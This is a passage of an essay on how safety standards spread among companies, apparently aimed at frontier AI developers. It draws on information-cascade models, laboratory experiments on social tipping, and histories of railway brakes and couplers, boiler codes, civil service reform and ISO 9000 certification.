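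If one company has adopted and the other has refused, their decisions cancel out and the third company is in the same position as the first. More generally, a cascade begins as soon as adoptions outnumber refusals by two, or the reverse.

The chance that a good standard wins follows from these rules. If the standard works, the first company adopts with probability p. The second then adopts if its assessment is favourable, with probability p, or if its assessment is unfavourable and the coin comes up for adoption, with probability (1 − p)/2. The chance of two adoptions is therefore

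p × [p + (1 − p)/2] = p(p + 1)/2

The two companies split with probability p(1 − p), in which case the process begins again. Writing C for the overall chance of a correct cascade gives

C = p(p + 1)/2 + p(1 − p) × C

and solving for C gives

C = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

| Reliability of each assessment (p) | Chance of a correct cascade | Chance of a wrong cascade | Average number of decisions before it begins |
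|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 49% | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 6% | 2.2 |

Weak assessments barely delay the cascade. Even with p close to one half, the chance that ten companies decide without starting a cascade is about 0.1 percent. A sector whose companies know almost nothing will settle on a common decision nearly as fast as a well-informed sector, and that decision will be wrong almost half the time.

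The companies could do much better by sharing their assessments. If eleven companies published assessments that were each 70 percent reliable and everyone followed the majority, they would be right 92 percent of the time instead of 75. When companies see only one another's decisions, they get less than half of the improvement that full sharing would eventually bring, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of this research. When their assessments are very unreliable, they get almost none of it.

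### The same companies in a different order

The order in which companies decide can determine whether a sector adopts a standard. Suppose two of four companies have favourable assessments of the standard and two have unfavourable ones. If the two with favourable assessments decide first, the whole sector adopts it, but if the other two do, quite possibly no company ever will.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a more extreme example with two restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially believes there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. Of 100 people, 99 then receive private tips in favour of B, but the one with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The next person's tip for B cancels out what she learned from that choice, so she relies on her initial belief and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing new from her choice and reasons the same way, as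 does everyone after, so all 100 end up at A.

A slight prejudice of this kind would handicap a safety standard. If companies begin by leaning 51 to 49 against it, a single refusal at the start stops adoption for good, while universal adoption still requires a lead of two adoptions. With assessments that are 70 percent reliable, a good standard's chance of success falls from 75 percent to 62 percent.

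Bikhchandani and his co-authors thought the history of tonsillectomy fitted their model. For decades, surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938 the operation was half as common in some regions of England as in the country as a whole, and three times as common in others. Investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. Separate cascades on weak evidence would produce this pattern, but we can't tell from the regional figures whether doctors were copying one another or had trained under different teachers.

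### What companies can see, and what it costs them to find out

A company that adopts a safety standard may announce it, but one that considers the standard and declines usually says nothing. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011) in which companies see only the number of adopters and don't know how many others have already decided. A cascade of refusals cannot start in this model, because a company that sees no adopters might simply be the first to decide. In a large population, a cascade of adoptions is certain, whether or not the practice is good. This result is close to that of the bandwagon model at high ambiguity.

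Companies can infer more from a standard having few adopters if they know roughly how late they are. A company that looks at a three-year-old standard with two adopters will suspect that many others have looked at it and declined. Herrera and Hörner (2013) found that cascades in either direction are possible when decision-makers have this rough sense of timing. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence against a new standard, but stronger evidence as the standard ages.

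Assessing a standard also costs money, and even a small cost makes copying worse. The first company may pay for an assessment. The second can see the first company's decision for free, and its own assessment could at most leave the evidence evenly balanced, so paying for one would be a waste. Every later company reasons the same way. The whole sector ends up relying on one assessment, so with p at 0.7 it is right 70 percent of the time instead of 75.

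The option of a half measure can stop companies learning anything from one another's decisions. The 2021 survey considers companies that can choose a point midway between refusing and adopting, where the loss from a mistake is the square of its size. A company with a favourable assessment that is 70 percent reliable has an expected loss of 0.3 if it adopts fully and 0.25 if it goes halfway. It therefore goes halfway, as it would with an unfavourable assessment, so its decision reveals nothing about its assessment and every later company does the same. A safety pledge that asks little of its signatories could have this effect. Every company might sign without learning whether the others thought the full standard worthwhile.

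A finer range of options eventually helps, because companies with different assessments then choose different options. When assessments are 70 percent reliable, moving from three options to five cuts the typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. When they are only 51 percent reliable, 49 options are no better than three.

### Why informational cascades break

An informational cascade rests on the assessments of the few companies that decided before it began, however long it lasts. With p at 0.7, the odds that the standard works are about 3 to 1 after two adoptions and still about 3 to 1 after two hundred.

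Suppose a research institute now publishes an unfavourable study, no more reliable than any one company's assessment. The odds that the standard works fall to 1.3 to 1 for every company. A company whose own assessment is also unfavourable now thinks the standard is more likely to fail than to work, so it declines. Companies are using their own information again, and a few unfavourable assessments in a row could start a cascade of refusals. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that even a study slightly less reliable than a single private assessment can break a cascade of any length.

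A bandwagon becomes harder for bad news to stop as it grows. With an ambiguity of 0.2 and fifteen adopters, a company that expects a loss of 1 has a B of 2, so bad news would have to lower its assessment by 2 to change its decision. Each further adopter adds another 0.2. Adoption that rests on shared technical benefits or on penalties for staying out also becomes harder to stop as it grows. If these benefits or penalties develop after a standard has first spread through copying, the standard may survive news that would have stopped it a year earlier.

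The 1992 paper gives a possible case of a sudden reversal. Among 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village, the share planting a new hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3 percent because the villagers had decided the hybrid tasted worse. But the growers could see the yield and taste the result for themselves, so they may not have copied one another much when they adopted the hybrid.

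Repeated public reports tend to move a sector toward the correct choice. In a calculation with 1,000 decisions and assessments that are 75 percent reliable, the chance of ending in the correct cascade is 81 percent with no public reports. It rises to 86 percent with an average of one report and to 98 percent with an average of ten.

A report published before any company has decided can do harm. If it is slightly more reliable than a private assessment, the first company follows it and so does every other company. When private assessments are right about 70 percent of the time, the companies then choose correctly about 70 percent of the time instead of 75, because the report has displaced their own assessments. A first mover that others believe to be slightly better informed has the same effect. The remedy in both 1992 papers is to have some early deciders choose without seeing one another's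 choices. For a safety standard, that could mean a trial in which several companies report their conclusions on the same day.

This fragility depends on companies realising that most earlier adopters were copying. A company that mistakes ten adoptions for ten independent assessments, each 70 percent reliable, will put the odds that the standard works at nearly 5,000 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. One bad study would not change its decision. The 2021 survey reports several models in which people double-count in this way and become more confident in a wrong choice as the cascade gets longer. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people copy as these models predict.

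### When the outcome is hard to forecast

Weak evidence makes it unpredictable how far adoption will spread when ambiguity is moderate and only a few companies expect to gain from adopting. The spread depends on whether those few happen to be enough for the next company to adopt too, on their reputations, and on how quickly results come out.

A cascade's direction becomes unpredictable when companies decide in turn, treat refusals as judgements on the standard, and start out almost evenly divided. Before anyone has decided, the best forecast for a good standard is C, which is hardly better than a coin toss if assessments are poor. After two or three decisions, the remaining companies' choices become easy to predict, at least until news arrives. The early movers have a large influence here, but they may differ from the other companies only in having had to decide first.

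Timing is a separate difficulty, because real companies can usually put off a decision, and each would like to see what the others do first. Bikhchandani and his co-authors pointed out in 1992 that the company with the best information gains least from waiting, so it will tend to go first, other things being equal. But if no company is much better informed than the others, a standard may sit unused for years until one company's circumstances force a decision, and the rest may then follow within months.

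Changing conditions also make it uncertain when a cascade will reverse. In one of the paper's examples, after a cascade has lasted 100 decisions, there is a 10 percent chance that the value of the practice is redrawn, and so a 5 percent chance that the right choice changes. Companies know that the value may have been redrawn, but not the result. If their assessments are 90 percent reliable, the probability that the sector switches is more than 9 percent, nearly twice the probability that the right choice has changed, because the possibility of change makes companies consult their own assessments again.

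Weak evidence makes wide adoption likely, rather than uncertain, when at least one company expects to gain, ambiguity is high, and refusals go unseen or are ignored.

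## Experiments on whether groups tip and whether tipping can be forecast

Nobody can rerun a sector to see whether a safety standard that stalled at two companies would stall again, but experimenters can start several similar groups of paid volunteers from the same point and compare the results. A forecaster may want to know which of several rival standards will win, whether a particular standard will spread through the sector, or when it will spread. Experimenters have had the most success forecasting whether a group will tip.

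### Which option wins

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight separate copies of the market, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song. All eight copies had the same songs and the same kind of visitor, and began with no downloads.

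To measure unpredictability, Salganik and his co-authors averaged the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of copies. These differences were larger than those between random halves of the visitors who had chosen alone. In all eight copies, downloads were also more unequal than among those visitors, with popular songs taking a larger share and unpopular songs a smaller one. Unpredictability and inequality both increased in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. Some of that increase may be due to position, because a song at the top of a list is easier to find.

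The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the visitors who chose alone. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A forecaster who knew every song's quality could therefore rule out some songs as winners but could not name the actual winner. A later repetition with people of quite different backgrounds and tastes confirmed the findings.

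In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention add to it. Safety standards give another reason to expect stronger influence, because a company can't try out a standard as easily as a visitor could judge a song by listening to it. But visitors could download as many of the 48 songs as they liked, while a company usually considers one or two standards and pays for each.

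Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the simpler case of a choice between two options. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse. Students in groups of six took turns drawing a ball from an urn chosen at random and guessing aloud which urn it was. Each could hear the earlier guesses but not see the earlier draws, and earned money for a correct guess. In the main version, early guesses were lopsided enough for a cascade in 56 rounds, and a cascade formed in 41 of them.

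Later experimenters repeated the task many times, and they disagree about how well people do at it. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled 13 experiments and found that when people would have earned more by following others, they stuck with their own draw most of the time. The average person went against their own draw only if the odds that it was misleading were more than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

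Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in that calculation. Weizsäcker had estimated the make-up of the urns from the draws in the data, although the participants had been told the true make-up, and the noise this added made their decisions look worse than they were. When Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors simulated players with correct beliefs who seldom made mistakes, these players followed others in 88 percent of the cases where they should have, but Weizsäcker's method gave a figure of 61 percent.

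Using the true values and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, they found that participants followed others in 60 percent of the cases where doing so paid, compared with the 44 percent Weizsäcker found. Participants relied on their own draw in 92 percent of the cases where that paid. The average person switched to following others at odds of about 1.6 to 1. The mistakes cost participants fairly little, because in the cases where they should have followed others, they still earned 87 percent of what they could have.

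A mild reluctance to copy others helps the group. Suppose that companies' private assessments are 70 percent reliable and that each company needs odds of 1.6 to 1 that its own assessment is wrong before it goes against it. If the second company's assessment conflicts with the first company's decision, the second company then follows its own assessment instead of choosing at random as in the model, so its decision reveals more about what it privately concluded. Two adoptions in a row are still enough to start a cascade, but the chance that the cascade is correct rises from 75 to 84 percent. Real participants are less consistent and often break short cascades. This makes the sequence of choices harder to forecast but gives the group more chances to escape a wrong cascade.

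### Whether a group tips

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied groups in which a minority wanted to replace an existing convention. They recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face, and each partner typed a name for it. They each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw their partner's answer but did not know the size of their group.

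Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the experimenters then began to type a different name and kept using it throughout. In the five groups where confederates made up 21 percent or less, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, at least 72 percent of the others adopted it. For one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name spread.

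The experiment had ten groups, too few to locate the tipping point more precisely than between 21 and 25 percent. Centola and his co-authors had predicted the tipping point before the experiment, using a model in which each person remembers the last M names that partners used and types the most common one. Data from earlier experiments suggested that M was about 12.

The prediction follows from an equation much like Granovetter's. Let C be the committed share of the group and x the share of all answers that use the new name. Let g(x) be the chance that the new name fills more than half of a person's memory, with a coin toss to settle ties. Then

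x = C + (1 − C) × g(x)

If a quarter of answers use the new name, a person who remembers 12 meetings has a 1.4 percent chance of having heard it at least seven times and a 4 percent chance of a tie. About 3 percent of the uncommitted members will therefore use it by chance. Their answers make the new name more common, so other uncommitted members become more likely to use it too. This process stalls at a low level if committed members make up less than 24.2 percent of the group, but above that share it continues until the whole group has switched.

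Other memories and payoffs give other tipping points:

| Meetings remembered | What a match on the new name pays | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Same as the old name | 11% |
| 12 | Same as the old name | 24% |
| 100 | Same as the old name | About 40% |
| 12 | Twice as much | Just under 10% |
| 12 | Half as much | About 43% |

The first four rows agree with the simulations in the *Supplementary Materials* to Centola and his co-authors' paper, and the last row follows from the equation. A longer memory makes the old name harder to replace because chance runs of the new name become rarer. If the new name pays twice as much, a person switches after hearing it in just over a third of meetings instead of half. With a memory of four, g(x) is 3x² − 2x³, the same curve as for the large sector in Ishikawa and Fontanari's example, so the critical share is again one-ninth.

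Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25 percent to be a universal value, and that a bias towards the established convention would make the required minority only slightly larger. This holds for a slight bias, which raises the requirement to about 29 percent under the same equation, but not for a twofold difference in payoffs.

More recent work also treats the figure as variable. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20 to 30 percent as the typical range for social conventions, but notes that it is sensitive to the group's structure and to how people think. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, report that the size of the minority needed depends on who is connected to whom. They also describe studies that looked for the share of black residents at which white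 residents left US neighbourhoods. Early studies found no universal tipping point, and later ones found a separate one for each city, associated with racial attitudes that changed over the decades.

Naming games are also unusually favourable to tipping. Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, compares them to choosing a side of the road, which Sweden changed within ten minutes one morning in 1967. Drivers care only about making the same choice as everyone else, and their preferences are alike and do not change. None of this is true of a safety standard, which has costs and benefits of its own that differ between companies.

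Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, dropped all of these conditions. They put 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In every round, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. After that, each person who still earned more from blue had a one-in-ten chance per round of starting to earn more from green, until nearly everybody would have been better off if the group had switched to green. Two partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which was larger for the one whose colour was rarer in the group, so the first people to choose green paid the most.

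If b is the extra benefit from a person's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty, the tipping threshold (the share of the group that must have switched before an ordinary member gains by switching too) is

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

Some people will switch earlier because they think it will lead others to switch. If someone believes that switching now will speed up the change by γ rounds, their threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p. This falls to zero when γ reaches p/b − 1, which is 1.5 rounds when the group's tipping threshold is 30 percent and about six rounds when it is 43 percent. Andreoni and his co-authors estimated that γ had a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. More than half of those who preferred green would then go first in the 30 percent case, compared with about one in a hundred in the 43 percent case. The model therefore predicts a sharp drop rather than a gradual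 decline, and they put that drop at around 35 percent.

| What the experimenters changed | Tipping threshold | Groups that abandoned blue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
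| Public information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for early switchers if their colour won | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. It also did well when Andreoni and his co-authors fitted it to half the conditions and used it to predict the rest, and it gave the right outcome for all ten of Centola's groups. These results are the best evidence that tipping can be forecast from measured incentives.

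The last five rows show how much the forecast depends on expectations. A forecast based on incentives alone would have predicted no tipping in those 30 groups, but 16 of them tipped. Across all 54 groups, it would have been right 37 times. A higher γ in the model can account for the difference, and Andreoni and his co-authors did expect the poll and the public information to work better than smaller groups or faster news. But they calculated the rise in γ from the groups' later behavior, so a forecaster could not have used those values in advance.

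A poll worked best because people who already wanted to change learned from it that most of the others did too. Faster news about behaviour had the opposite effect in most groups, because people saw that nearly everyone was still choosing blue and made fewer attempts to start a change. In the groups that set their own penalties, members raised them over time, particularly after a costly mismatch. The higher penalties kept these groups on the worse colour, which spared them the cost of a transition.

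The prize led some people in every group to switch early, but it changed the outcome in only half of the groups because it offered nothing to the slightly more cautious people who had to switch next. People who were more tolerant of risk and disliked conformity were more likely to go first, while men and women did not differ. Most of those who went first would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in groups that changed.

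### When it tips

The score of 23 out of 24 does not measure timing, because it depends on what a group was doing in its last five rounds. A group can be past its tipping point for a long time before an observer could tell. In simulations of 1,000 people by Centola and colleagues, even a committed half of the population had not fully converted the rest after 20 rounds. After 45 rounds, the average length of the real experiments, a committed minority of 25 to 30 percent was not certain to have won. After 100 rounds, nearly every minority above the tipping point had succeeded.

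Adoption figures give little warning of tipping. Efferson simulated a group like Andreoni's in which incentives moved steadily towards green from the start. Behaviour hardly changed for five rounds, but the whole group had switched by the ninth. Asking people about their preferences would have revealed the coming change while the number choosing green was still almost flat. Krueger and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether such thresholds can be detected in practice.

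Delay can also stop a change altogether. Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015), in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, ran a laboratory experiment in which people had to support a new norm some time before it could take effect. Both the lag and a requirement for more supporters made them more likely to keep a norm they disliked. Talking helped them choose the better norm, but it did not reliably bring about the change when they were very unsure whether it would happen. A frontier safety framework has a similar lag, because a company commits itself and hires staff long before it learns whether its rivals will do the same.

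### From paid individuals to companies

Nearly all of the participants were students or web users who made decisions alone for small sums of money. Andreoni's students earned an average of $36. *Information Cascades* reports a version of the urn task with financial market professionals, but they too were individuals, not firms. Applying these results to AI developers therefore requires several assumptions that the experiments did not test.

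Companies can usually see who has adopted a standard and can talk to one another, while Centola's participants did not know how many others there were. Better information could make an industry easier to tip, as the poll did, or discourage the first movers, as instant news did. The effect probably depends on whether companies learn what their rivals want or only what they are doing. Knowing what rivals want is more useful, but lawyers may make that information scarce because they tend to be wary of competitors discussing their plans. A trade association or a regulator could collect it through a confidential poll and publish only the totals.

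A company's board also makes decisions differently from a student in an experiment. The people who went first in Andreoni's groups tended to be nonconformists, whom a committee may outvote, though it can't outvote a founder who controls the company. Legal review should make accidental adoptions rarer, and such accidents made large groups predictable in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations. A regulator can change the benefit or the penalty for everyone at once, as only the experimenters could in the laboratory. In that case, forecasting adoption mostly requires predicting what the regulator will do.

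Some groups of companies might also resist more strongly than any of the students did. Efferson warns that a tipping point may not exist when people split into two groups whose identities depend on making opposite choices, and that persuading one group can make the other more resistant. An AI company that sells itself as the less restricted alternative would have more reason to stay out of a safety standard with each rival that joined.

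The small number of frontier developers also makes tipping hard to forecast. There are about ten of them, and three of the six groups of ten tipped under incentives that tipped none of the groups of 20. Even with the exact payoffs, forecasters could have predicted whether a group of ten would tip no better than a coin toss. The transitions in these groups were slow and full of mismatches, and members earned less on average than in any other condition.

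No forecaster knows a real company's payoffs that precisely. In Andreoni's formula, the cliff at 35 percent corresponds to a benefit of 0.3 times the maximum penalty. Suppose the penalty for moving alone is 100 and the company's analysts put the benefit of a safety standard between 20 and 40, a narrow range for a standard with so little evidence behind it. The model predicts that the sector stays as it is if the benefit is 20, which puts the tipping threshold at 40 percent, but changes if the benefit is 40, which puts the threshold at 30 percent.

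## How earlier technical and safety standards spread

The history of technical and safety standards shows how adoption works when companies face legislators, customers and insurers as well as one another. In experiments, researchers know what each choice pays the volunteers and see the outcome within a session. American railways, however, took 28 years to replace a coupling device that maimed thousands of men a year, while their managers disagreed about what safer equipment was worth. The benefits of some standards are also easier to measure than those of others. Clerks could count the deaths caused by the old couplers, for example, but nobody has settled how much a quality certificate improves a factory's products.

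### Couplers and brakes on American railways

In the 1870s, brakemen joined freight cars by going between them as they met, guiding an iron link into place and dropping a pin through it. In 1873, Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler that locked when the cars touched and opened with a lever at the side, so brakemen could stay out of the gap. Seventeen years later, only about 10 percent of rolling stock had automatic couplers (Hutchinson, 2012, *A Dangerous Ride*).

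The air brake, which George Westinghouse patented in 1869, let the engineer stop the whole train from the locomotive. Without it, brakemen had to walk along the roofs of moving cars and turn a brake wheel on each. By 1880, the automatic version was on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*.

Passenger trains got automatic air brakes and automatic couplers long before freight trains did. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman 1984) reports that in 1889, 92 percent of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, compared with fewer than 8 percent of freight cars. Hutchinson reports automatic couplers on about 95 percent of passenger cars and 6 percent of freight cars.

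Usselman's explanation is that railways constantly exchanged freight cars. Compressed air reaches the brakes through an unbroken pipe from the locomotive, so a car's air brake doesn't work if any car ahead of it is unequipped. If 8 percent of cars have air brakes and crews make up trains at random, the first five cars behind the locomotive will all have them in about three trains in a million. At 75 percent, they will all have them in nearly one train in four. Crews could shunt the equipped cars to the front, but that took time. Even a railway that was quite sure the brake worked could therefore have a high threshold.

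The Union Pacific, Central Pacific, Santa Fe and Northern Pacific escaped the problem and adopted the freight brake early. Usselman notes that common ownership made it easier for the western lines to act at the same time. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75 to 80 percent of its freight cars, according to a historical note published by Stanford University.

There were also doubts about the equipment. The Master Car Builders' Association, the industry's technical body, tested brakes on long freight trains at Burlington in 1886 and 1887. The brakes at the back came on well after those at the front. Westinghouse enlarged the air pipe and altered the valves, which removed most of the delay. Hutchinson says the trials also led the association to promote Janney's coupler, and it adopted a standard outline so that different makers' couplers would lock together. According to Aldrich's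 *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, railways began to fit the new equipment after 1888, and it raised productivity as well as safety.

The economic historian Albert Fishlow later calculated that air brakes did far less for productivity than steel rails did, and suggested that the railways had been rational to wait. Usselman replies that, judging by their letters, the managers did not know what the economic effects would be. The companies paying for the brakes therefore had strong evidence that they would prevent deaths, but only weak evidence that they would raise profits.

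In 1889 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, published its first national accident statistics. Coupling accidents killed about 300 railway employees that year and injured about 6,800. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in 1893, when roughly a quarter of railway equipment had automatic couplers. The act required automatic couplers on every car in interstate traffic from January 1898, and enough braked cars in each train for the engineer to control it. Each violation carried a $100 fine (McDonald 1993, *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*). Railways also lost the standard court defence that an employee had accepted the risk by continuing to work with unlawful equipment.

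Another clause of the law, formally *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, put pressure on reluctant companies. Congress allowed a railway that had equipped its own cars to refuse cars from other lines that lacked compatible brakes. A small line that depended on traffic from a larger neighbour could now lose that traffic if it did not fit compatible brakes, even if it saw little value in them.

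Even so, many companies waited. In April 1898, Railroad Gazette's *Interlocking* page summarised the official returns for the years up to 1897. Of the 652 companies, 42, most of them very small, had equipped everything they owned, and 483 had equipped part of it. The other 127, nearly one in five, had taken no steps at all, despite the law and the example of the others.

The railways had reason to expect more time. The commission gave them two more years in December 1897 and another seven months in December 1899, according to two entries in a catalogue of government documents, *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2* and *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*. Many railways had said that they could not afford brakes because of the depression of the mid-1890s. About 98 percent of freight cars had automatic couplers by mid-1901, less than a year after the final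 deadline.

Brakes took a little longer because the law required less. The required share of braked cars in a train was 50 percent in 1903, 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910, according to McDonald. By 1910 the railways had exceeded the minimum, with train brakes on all but 27,809 of 2,135,121 freight cars, according to Webb's *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*. An owner could not know which trains a car would join, so leaving 15 percent of the fleet without brakes would have saved little and caused a lot of trouble. The law had raised adoption to a level where the shared technical benefits were enough to drive it further.

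The equipment saved lives, but the count of equipped cars overstated how many had working couplers. McDonald's figures work out to 1.7 coupling deaths and 49 injuries per thousand trainmen in 1893, compared with 0.8 deaths and 11 injuries in 1901. By 1904 the rates had risen again, to 1.1 and 14. That year the commission found defective couplers on 20 percent of the nation's cars, and Hutchinson blames these for most of the remaining casualties. By 1910 the railways had reduced the share of defective couplers to about 1 percent.

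### Boilers and the insurers

The railways' regulator had to collect accident figures before anyone could use them as evidence, but insurers had been collecting figures on steam boiler accidents for decades. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers before insuring them, and its journal listed several hundred explosions a year in the early 1900s. Owners who wanted insurance had to satisfy the inspector, so companies adopted the standard one at a time without needing to copy a competitor.

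Insurers' standards did not apply to owners who went without insurance. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state issued legally binding rules for boiler construction two years later, and Ohio followed in 1911 with rules modelled on them. Manufacturers then worried that every state might write its own rules and they would have to build a different boiler for each. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911, which produced a common code, dated 1914, that states could write into law. From 1919 a national board of state inspectors helped manufacturers sell boilers approved in one state to buyers in other states.

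Copying played a part here, but mostly among governments. Ohio copied the text of its rules from Massachusetts, although it had also had explosions and might have legislated anyway. A manufacturer with customers in both states had little choice about following the rules.

### Early adopters with a problem, later ones with a convention

On the railways, better evidence, growing adoption and a new law all came within a few years, so it is hard to say what each contributed. Civil service reform in American cities allows a better comparison, because some states required their cities to adopt it while others let them choose. The reform replaced political patronage with examinations and fixed procedures for hiring city staff.

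Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker compared the two groups in 1983, using records from 1880 to 1935. Cities under a state order adopted the reform quickly. In the other states it spread gradually. Before about 1915, the adopters tended to be cities with a problem that the reform might solve, and a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt. After that, those characteristics became steadily less predictive. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that civil service procedures had become expected of a proper city, so cities adopted them whether or not they had the original problem.

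Rumelt found the same pattern when firms adopted the multidivisional structure, and the evidence has the same weakness in both cases. Tolbert and Zucker inferred that cities were following convention because other factors stopped predicting reform, but this can happen without any city copying another. Suppose cities with many immigrants reformed early because they often had corrupt political machines. By 1915 most of the corrupt cities have reformed, so the high-immigration cities that have not yet reformed are mostly honest ones, which are no more likely to reform than other cities. Immigration then stops predicting reform, and it looks as though convention has taken over.

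A later study, *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, also makes the second stage less certain. It followed 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that when and where reform occurred depended largely on state rules and city characteristics, including size, share of foreign-born residents and how the council was elected. If these characteristics mattered throughout the period, convention would explain less of the later reform. But a single estimate for forty years could combine a strong early effect with a weak late one, so the study does not rule out the two stages. Neither result casts doubt on the effect of a state order.

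Rossman (2009), in *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy*, took the idea of convention further by distinguishing a practice from the type of practice it belongs to. Doctors began prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline almost as soon as they heard of it, because they already accepted antibiotics and knew how to judge one. Iowa farmers had taken far longer to adopt hybrid maize, because they had to accept both a new seed and the new idea of buying seed every year instead of saving it. Most said they waited to see it work for a neighbour.

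Hybrid sorghum suited the dry southwest of Kansas, but farmers there knew little about hybrid seed and adopted it slowly. Although it was much less useful in the northeast, farmers there had already grown hybrid maize, and they planted 27 percent of their sorghum acreage with the new seed in its first season. They would have planted more if the seed company had not run out.

The difference should show in the shape of the adoption curve. Rossman uses a standard equation from marketing research, in which F is the share that has already adopted and f is the share that adopts in the next period:

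f = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

Here p measures how readily companies adopt independently, and q measures how strongly earlier adopters influence them. If p is 0.2 and q is zero, 20 percent of the sector adopts in the first year, 16 percent in the second and 13 percent in the third, so growth is fastest at the start. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.8, the yearly figures are 1.0, 1.8, 3.1 and 5.4 percent, and adoption follows an S-shaped curve. In Rossman's simulation, the first practice of a new type spread slowly, along an S-shaped curve. Once 30 or 40 practices of that type were in use, a new one spread fastest at the beginning because hardly anyone waited for others to adopt it.

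These results come from an argument, illustrated with existing studies, and a simulation whose settings Rossman chose, so they are not a field test. When Rossman (2014) published a revised version under the same title, the sociologist David Strang objected that he expected accepted practices to spread more easily by imitation, because companies talk openly about them and hide disreputable ones. He pointed to a study of two devices that American firms used around takeovers. The more respectable one, the "poison pill", spread faster than the "golden parachute" and could spread through weaker social ties. Rossman agreed that secrecy weakens some kinds of influence but not others, since a person who tells no friends about downloading an app still adds to its public download count. He added that secrecy does not make people readier to adopt on their own. The two positions are compatible if growing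 acceptance first makes a practice easier to copy and full acceptance then makes copying unnecessary.

### Certificates that customers asked for

ISO 9000 is a family of quality management standards first published in 1987. A certificate shows that a company has documented procedures and follows them, but not that its products are good. Researchers have argued since 1987 about how much the standards improve products. *Follow the Small?* (Terlaak and King, 2007), a study of which adopters influence others, puts worldwide adoption at more than 500,000 organisations by 2003. A standard can evidently spread widely without clear proof of its technical benefits.

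Pressure from customers explains much of this. A certificate lets a distant buyer learn something about a supplier without visiting its factory. In a 2002 paper, Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson compared certification in 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. They found more of it where the state and foreign multinationals, both powerful customers, had a larger presence. Certification also spread between countries that traded heavily with each other, which is consistent with a chain of buyers making demands of their suppliers.

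Guler and her co-authors found a second kind of influence, between countries with similar positions in world trade, which they interpreted as learning and competitive imitation. Two countries that sell similar goods to the same buyers need not trade with each other, so a contract between them cannot be why one follows the other. Firms may have feared losing orders to certified rivals, in which case customers were again driving adoption, but indirectly. We can't determine individual managers' motives from national totals.

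Cost limited the spread of certification. Terlaak and King cite a survey of petrochemical companies in which certification cost about $9 per $1,000 of sales for firms selling less than $25 million a year, and about $1 for firms selling between $25 million and $100 million. Small firms therefore needed much stronger pressure from customers to certify, and many never faced it.

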